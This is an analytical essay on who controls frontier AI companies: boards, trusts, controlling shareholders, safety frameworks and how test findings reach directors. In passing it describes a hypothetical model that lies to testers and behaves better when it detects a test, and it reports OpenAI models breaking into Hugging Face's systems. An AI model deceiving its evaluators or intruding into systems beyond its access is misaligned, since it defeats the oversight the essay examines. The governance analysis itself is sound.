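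The main objection to protecting Anthropic's founders from investors is that it also protects them when their judgment is bad. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but points out that it concentrates authority in a small group for years. If the founders became reckless, or came to believe that only Anthropic could be trusted to win the race, public shareholders could not replace them. The trust's four directors could still outvote the founders, which is a strong reason to want trustees who do not owe their position to the founders' circle.

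The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's illustrates the opposite problem. Its independent board kept authority over the brand's social mission after Unilever bought the company, and a dispute over how the board used that authority led several US states to divest almost $1 billion of pension holdings. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the directors could do whatever they wanted to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's override addresses this complaint by letting founders and employees act if the trustees behave badly, but it also means that trustees can lose their power for being unpopular enough, even if they behave well.

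The trust probably can't be completely independent and also have an easy remedy for bad trustees. Anthropic could still make it safer by keeping all the trust's board seats full, adding trustees who understand alignment research, and requiring more than a bare majority of employees for an override. The first two don't require changing the trust's powers, and the trustees can mostly carry them out themselves.

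No public dispute has tested any of these rules. The trust is not known to have ordered a delay through its directors, removed a director or resisted an attempt to change the trust. This may be because the founders and trustees agree about safety, which would be unsurprising since the founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees may instead prefer to settle disagreements privately, or they may seldom look closely enough to disagree.

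## Meta, SpaceX and Google: boards under a controlling shareholder or parent company

Anthropic's directors can overrule the chief executive and keep their seats, because a trust chooses most of them. Directors at Meta and SpaceX lack that protection because they depend on the chief executive for their seats. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once asked for more independence than their parent company would give them, and they had no votes to force it to agree.

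### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), although he owned about 13.5% of the shares. Nearly all his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. He is also chairman and chief executive.

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, which is more than those rules require of a controlled company. The independent directors regularly meet without management, and the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can call a special meeting of the whole board.

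Suppose the model in the March example is Meta's, and these eleven directors vote for three more months of testing, from 1 March to 30 May. They could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive if he ignored the vote. But Meta's directors stand for election every year, and his votes decide the result. Meta held its 2026 annual meeting on 27 May. If the meeting fell on that date, he could replace the directors three days before the testing was due to end. He might not have to wait that long, since Delaware law generally lets holders of a majority of votes remove directors between meetings unless the company's charter prevents it.

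Meta's 2026 board election showed how little other shareholders' opinions matter. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won 82.7% of the vote despite having missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings. The newsletter writer corpgov estimated in *Meta AGM Results* that he would have got 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares. Zuckerberg could also replace a director whom every outside investor supported.

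Meta has no board committee devoted to AI risk. Its audit and privacy committee oversees the company's accounts, cybersecurity, young users' wellbeing and product compliance, which includes generative AI. A newer risk and strategy committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Meta created it in June 2025, and it met twice that year. Its four members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The safety team could reasonably take the deception tests to either committee, but Meta does not describe either as having the power to stop a release.

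Meta's directors can be sued even though Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote. NorthStar Asset Management, whose pension fund is a Meta shareholder, noted in a statement printed in Meta's proxy that a lawsuit over the board's oversight of users' data had ended in a $190 million settlement. Even directors who would never vote against Zuckerberg therefore have a reason to take their duty to watch for danger seriously.

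### SpaceX and the end of xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company published its plans for a listing in May 2026, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported. The public share sale in June probably reduced that a little. But his Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, so he could still choose most of the directors if he lost his majority of the total vote.

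SpaceX's directors, unlike Meta's, also cannot dismiss their chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Overseers of public pension funds objected in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. The board could order three more months of testing for a Grok model. If Musk released the model anyway, the directors could record their objections and resign, but they could not dismiss him.

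In early 2024 Musk described a more moderate arrangement for Tesla, his car company, writing that he wanted a stake that was "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes the post and explains that SpaceX, as a controlled company, does not need a mostly independent board or independent pay and nominating committees. It must still have an independent audit committee. Public reports on the filing do not mention a committee for AI risk, so a worried safety researcher might have to take the deception tests to directors whose main job is checking the company's accounts.

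xAI gave up a legal commitment to the public before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Musk had set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report on the company's progress.

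xAI ended this status on 9 May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted, and his complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A year later, xAI's own lawyers were still calling it a benefit corporation in court. It did not restore the status when it merged with X, Musk's social network.

The public probably lost few enforceable rights, but xAI no longer had to report on its effects on society. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had never been part of a charity, so apparently only its owners had to agree to the change. A public benefit commitment offers little protection if the person it is supposed to restrain can cancel it.

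### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's senior managers later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The second proposal suggests they wanted some protection from commercial pressure as well as more freedom to run their own business.

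DeepMind's managers had wanted a check on their parent company, but Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's managers had very little bargaining power because Alphabet owned the company. They could make requests of Alphabet, or they could resign and leave the models behind. OpenAI's directors at least had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman.

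DeepMind has since moved closer to Google. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both could be partly right, because researchers can choose their own projects and still have no say over what Google sells.

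In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after campaigning internally for months and trying to win over Jeff Dean, the chief scientist. Some London staff also began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service. The employees who objected were a tiny part of Google's workforce, so they had far less influence than the OpenAI staff who backed Altman.

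Dean left in August to start a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that did not serve its narrow financial interests. Dean has more legal freedom than DeepMind's managers got, but Google will still invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing.

### Who approves a Google model

Google has not made clear who has the final say over a frontier release. Kavukcuoglu runs the unit and reports to Pichai, so Kavukcuoglu probably approves releases under Google's safety framework, and Pichai can probably overrule him. If the two disagreed about the March release, Pichai would presumably win, whichever of them wanted the three months.

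Alphabet's board could overrule both, and its Risk and Compliance Committee could hear about the deception tests. The board created the committee, which met once in 2025, in October of that year, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, so they can replace the board together but not alone. If they disagreed about a delay, other shareholders would decide board elections.

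Brin has also come out of retirement to work on Gemini, and one engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". An Alphabet director who wanted to hold back a Gemini model might therefore be opposing one of the two people who control who gets elected to the board.

Google missed several release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in the summer of 2026. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the company's neglect of coding abilities, so Google's delays are not necessarily a sign of caution.

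### What shareholders voted for

Votes at Alphabet and Meta allow a rough test of the common assumption that shareholders push for speed and resist spending on safety. In June 2025 Alphabet's shareholders rejected three proposals for reports on the risks its AI might pose to free speech, public welfare and human rights (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech*, 2025). Meta's ballot that year included proposals on deepfakes and on oversight of AI data (Quartr, *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*). Meta's board opposed both, which made their defeat almost certain.

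The official percentages understate support among outside shareholders. In 2026 Meta's shareholders cast about 4.95 billion votes for or against a proposal for a report on AI data, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and Zuckerberg controlled 3.42 billion of them. If he voted against it, the proposal could have won at most 31%, even with every other vote in favour. The last column of the table therefore estimates the result without the controlling holders' votes.

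| Company and year | Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without controlling holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on AI data use | 12.3% | No estimate |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
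| Meta 2026 | Report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta 2026 | Data protection review of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet 2026 | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta 2026 | One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The estimates assume that the controlling holders voted with the board. The Alphabet figures also leave out all Class B shares, including some that belong to neither Page nor Brin.

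Roughly a third of outside votes at both companies supported a report on AI data, so shareholders do not always oppose oversight of AI. But most outside votes opposed the report, even though it would cost these companies almost nothing. None of the 2026 proposals asked for a delay or for more spending on testing, so an investor could have supported all of them and still wanted the March model released on time.

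The proposals also dealt mostly with privacy, misinformation and the sources of training data, not with models that deceive their testers. The proposal closest to board control of AI risk would have added AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* supported it on financial grounds, arguing that good oversight would make harm less likely and cheaper to put right. The proposal won an estimated 11.5% of outside votes. Alphabet's board replied that it already had the new Risk and Compliance Committee, which may have satisfied some investors.

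Support can also change quickly. According to ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), supporters of a 2025 proposal on online hate at Meta calculated that it won more than 46% of the votes, excluding Zuckerberg's. Corpgov estimates that a similar proposal won only 21.3% in 2026, though the two calculations may not use the same method.

NorthStar reported that Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after its spending on AI alarmed investors. Shareholders can therefore want a company to go slower, but these investors were worried about the cost of AI, not its dangers. They might object just as much to an expensive testing programme.

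Outside investors agreed most strongly that each share should carry one vote. Under that rule, a director who was strict about safety would no longer depend on one or two people to keep their seat. But the new majority would be investors who mostly voted against even a report on AI data, so the director's seat might not be any more secure.

### When concentrated control helps safety

Zuckerberg kept control of Meta after its share price fell, when another chief executive might have faced a campaign to cut spending or resign. He used that freedom to keep investing in AI, but a cautious leader could use it to hold back a model. Meta's board defends the voting structure, saying it lets management focus on the long term. Anthropic's founders have similar protection through their 50.1% share. Musk, who backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, could delay a Grok model without investors' agreement.

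The same votes protect a leader who ignores the safety team. They also last so long that nobody can predict the leader's judgment over the whole period. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026) asks whether Musk, then 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares. SpaceX's prospectus does not name these people, so anyone who trusts Musk to be careful with AI would also have to trust successors they can't identify.

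The argument for concentrated control therefore depends mostly on who the leader is, and it is weakest where nobody else can stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release but cannot force the company to launch one. A similar committee at Meta could stop Zuckerberg from rushing out a model, while leaving him free to delay one for as long as he liked.

Zuckerberg has no obvious reason to accept such a committee voluntarily, but a regulator might be able to require one. An order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta's audit and privacy committee to meet special independence rules. Only a separate committee of independent directors can recommend who joins or leaves the audit and privacy committee. The order concerns privacy, but a similar one could cover the release of dangerous models.

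## Written safety policies: who decides and who can change them

So far, AI companies have mostly written their own safety rules, though a regulator could order a company to set up a safety committee. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published one.

If the framework in the March example barred the release of any model that deceives its testers, the safety team could point to the rule instead of arguing that three more months of testing are worth $2 billion. But the company wrote the rule, so the safety team also needs to know who can change it and whether they could do so before March 1.

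### Who decides under the current policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its released models and of some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who administers the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

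In the March example, Dario Amodei and the officer would therefore decide the release date. The officer could presumably block the launch by refusing to approve it, but would have to defy Amodei, who runs the company. The directors could still take back the decision, as any board can, but the policy does not give them a regular vote.

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation to management on two reports, one on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place while developing it. Executives have a lot of room to decide what "sufficiently" means.

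Google is the vaguest of the three about who decides. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable, and many begin "We assess that". ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an unsigned summary, refers to an internal body that must approve a written safety case before a wide release. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

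| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates | An internal body that Google does not clearly identify |
| The board's part | Approves some Risk Reports and receives the rest | A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees decisions and can halt a release | Unclear |
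| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | Probably management, perhaps with the committee's approval | Google, which reviews it periodically |

### Who can rewrite the policies

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees can advise against a change but cannot veto it. If a promise in the policy prevented the March release, a majority of directors could remove that promise at management's request, but management could not remove it alone.

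Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed the July version as current on 2 December. Some revisions strengthened oversight. An April 2026 revision, for example, gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Other revisions loosened rules that had proved awkward. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that in the policy's first year it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, and the company argued that the shorter one had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. The same revision dropped the idea of having the board approve tests in advance, which the company explained by saying that the best tests changed too quickly. Both explanations are reasonable,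 but the changes also show how easily a company can relax an inconvenient rule.

OpenAI also calls its framework a "living document". Management probably decides on changes, although the Safety and Security Committee's right to approve safety matters could well cover them. Google published four editions of its policy in 23 months, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (Rijo, 2026). The latest, from April 2026, added earlier warning levels and recommended stronger protection against theft of the most dangerous models, so companies can also use their freedom to revise a policy to make it stricter.

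### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's first policy, from September 2023, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, according to wording quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

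On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists of safeguards. The first contains those it plans to put in place whatever its rivals do. The second contains those it thinks the whole industry needs, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. If Anthropic lacks a safeguard on the second list, it must explain in a Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, but it no longer has to stop.

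The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. Some future models might be able to do the work of the few experts who can now design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to extend the protections it already uses for less dangerous models, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to such threats.

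Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

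Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is making the field advance about twice as fast as before.

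These promises do not cover the situation Anthropic expects, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. A promise would be most useful in that situation. A company loses little by being careful when its rivals are careful too, but it needs a binding rule when a reckless competitor is about to launch and its own customers are threatening to leave.

Two months before the revision, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that measure their risks against competitors' could weaken standards together, each citing another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. Anthropic's defence is that it now has to admit publicly when it thinks a model is dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports as a way for the company to signal that the industry's risks are unacceptably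 high, even if it decides to proceed. Such an admission might help to bring about regulation, but it would not delay the model, and the company would still earn money from taking the risk.

A company can weaken its promises and still be as cautious as before. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allowed this pause but probably did not require it, so management could presumably end it without breaking a promise. Under the 2023 wording, management would have needed either adequate safeguards or a new policy to do so.

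Anthropic's board probably approved the February rewrite and only consulted the trustees. The current amendment rule works this way, and the company describes its present governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. The trust could have insisted on the old promise only by choosing directors who would refuse to drop it. Years earlier, a participant in the LessWrong discussion had doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The rewrite is some evidence for that view, but the trustees may have agreed with management's reasoning.

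### When the board and the trust must both approve

The February revision also gave the trust something close to a veto in one kind of case. If a rival already sells a model that deceives people as often as the one in the March example, Amodei might argue that releasing Anthropic's model would add little danger. Anthropic calls this relative-risk argument "marginal risk analysis".

Anthropic can use the argument, but if it "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve it alone. The trustees could therefore delay the March release even if all the directors wanted it.

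Requiring more approval here is sensible because the relative-risk argument is tempting and hard to check. Executives usually know far more about their own model than about a rival's, and they benefit from believing the rival's is just as dangerous. The trustees have no shares that would gain value from the launch.

But the rule depends on how management presents its case. If the argument plays only a small part, Anthropic does not need the extra approvals, but it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. GovAI describes the February version more broadly, saying the approvals are necessary whenever a decision is "partly based" on the argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who want approval, but also makes judgment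 calls about how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

Executives can also avoid the rule by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there is little expected harm from known misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This claim is about Anthropic's own models and would not require approval from the board or the trust. It may well be correct, but an executive who expects the trustees to object has a reason to describe a risk as low instead of admitting that it is high and comparing it with a rival's.

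Another gap is that the board and the trust approve periodic Risk Reports rather than individual models. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, not for each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not clearly require the board and the trust to approve that analysis. If the last Risk Report came out in January, management might release a new model in March without another report.

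Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement. Under the policy, an outside reviewer checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but that could come months after a launch. If the trustees refused their approval, the board could remove the requirement from the policy, since it only has to consult them about changes. The trustees could respond by replacing directors. They would be in a stronger position if the board needed their consent to change this rule.

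### How OpenAI and Google treat rivals' models

OpenAI added its own provision about competitors in April 2025. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

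The last condition stops OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company. It still allows a gradual decline, since safeguards can be "stronger than the rival's" and still be weak if the rival has almost none. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument, while OpenAI's management can apparently make the adjustment unless the Safety and Security Committee steps in.

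Google treats the comparison as a routine part of its assessment. When someone could misuse a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk. The framework's rules for accepting risk do not require higher-level approval for this argument, so the people who normally approve a release can presumably rely on it.

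Deception would fall under a different part of Google's policy. In April 2026 the company introduced a warning level for "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances. If the March model reached this level, Google could still release it after deciding that its safeguards were good enough, or that the model was very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous. The GovAI researcher called the definition of the level "notably vague", so a safety team would have to argue over what it means before making the case that the model had reached the level.

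### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed serious risks for decades. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and accompanied each score with the supporting passages, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

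Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
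| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance covers board oversight, decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audits, risk culture and transparency. It has by far the largest gap between the typical company and the best practices, which suggests that companies could improve quickly by copying one another. They can appoint a risk officer or commission an audit without a scientific breakthrough, but estimating the chance that a model will escape human control might require one.

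Most companies had no senior officer for risk in their frameworks, so the median score on that criterion was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. The researchers also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies tended to promise only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, which gives a director no grounds to insist on those steps.

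The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company could appoint a powerless risk officer and still score well, while a careful company with a short policy would score badly. Some powers also come from other documents. For example, OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general protect its committee's power to halt a release, so someone who read only the framework would underestimate that power. The study came out before Anthropic's February revision, so the 34% reflects neither the weaker promise nor the new approval rule.

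### Weakening a policy without rewriting it

A company can apply its safety framework less strictly without changing the text. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but they also have other duties, and a director might no longer have one obvious person to ask whether the deception tests were finished.

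Google moved 90 people who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, out of DeepMind, starting in September. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that they joined the unit that handles public policy and government relations. This could make the assessors more independent, because they no longer work for the laboratory that builds the models. It could also make them more cautious about writing down bad news, because their new colleagues have to defend the company to officials.

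Companies can also change their thresholds. Google sets alert levels slightly below the points at which it considers a capability critical. When a model reaches an alert level, Google may change that level if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical point is still distant. This may be right if the original level was too low, but a board told only that no model exceeds its alert level would not know that the level had changed.

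### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, made some of these promises enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the state can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may encourage companies to write vague promises, because those are harder to break.

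SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its safety framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no regulator has to approve the change. These rules would have allowed Anthropic's February revision, which the company published and explained. The publication requirement makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, and it lets journalists, employees and directors compare the new text with the old one.

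New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Like California's law, the act relies mainly on disclosure and leaves companies to write their own protocols.

It is also unclear which promises the laws cover. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework showing how it meets California and European Union requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond those requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has a separate document for SB 53. A company that broke only its voluntary policy could argue that it had not violated the framework the law requires. Google has kept a single document, a choice the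 GovAI researcher tentatively welcomed.

The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. In the March example, a $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of the $2 billion in revenue the company would lose by waiting. But the laws could have a larger effect because directors have a duty not to break the law knowingly. Directors would risk personal liability if they knowingly allowed the March release when the framework required by California clearly barred it.

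They could avoid that risk by changing the framework first. At Anthropic, changing the Responsible Scaling Policy requires a board vote, so a director who opposed the launch would at least have a formal chance to object. Where management can amend the policy alone, directors might learn of the change only when the company publishes it, up to 30 days later.

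## What directors are told about safety

A board can halt a release only if it hears about the danger in time, and directors are often among the last in a company to find out.

### From a test result to a board paper

Suppose in early February a researcher finds that the model in the March example lied in 40 of 1,000 test conversations. She does not know why it lies, and she suspects the true rate is higher, because the model seems to behave better when it detects a test.

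Her team leader puts the 4% into a report on a dozen tests and moves her suspicion to an appendix because she can't yet prove it. The head of safety summarises the report for the executives who approve releases and writes that deception is slightly higher than in the previous model. The executives find this acceptable. Their paper for the directors, which the company's lawyers also edit, lists deception as an issue the team is monitoring.

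Each person in this chain had a reason to soften what they passed on, though nobody lied. The team leader did not want to seem alarmist, the head of safety wanted the executives to keep listening, and the lawyers knew that shareholders might one day demand the board's papers. As a result, the directors receive a statement that is true but gives them no reason to ask questions.

Safety reports have to be shortened for directors. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is more than 60 pages long, while the executive summary of the whole report is about four. A director with another job will read the summary, so whoever writes it has a lot of influence over what the board worries about.

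A concern can also fail to reach the board because the researcher decides that raising it isn't worth the trouble. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo was talking about publication, not board papers, but researchers who learn that the company doesn't want a finding published may also hesitate to press it internally.

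### What OpenAI's former directors said they were not told

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, has made the most specific complaints. On the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Her most serious complaint was that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked.

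*The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Keach Hagey, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) gives two examples. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The outside directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

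OpenAI has responded to some of Toner's claims. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to the outside review, which found that the old board had not removed Altman over product safety concerns. He and Larry Summers also wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The company said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and gave him no personal financial interest. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

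The reply about ChatGPT is reasonable up to a point, since management had little reason to expect that a new interface to an old model would become one of the fastest-growing products in history. But the launch also shows why directors can't rely on management to predict which launches will matter. The reply about the outside review is weaker, because the published findings don't establish whether Altman had told the directors the truth about the GPT-4 approvals.

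### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

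OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

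Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

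The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak could have done his job in good faith and still broken a rule that was new or unclear. OpenAI may also have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. The three deny being the source of a leak to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the resulting article damaged their own work.

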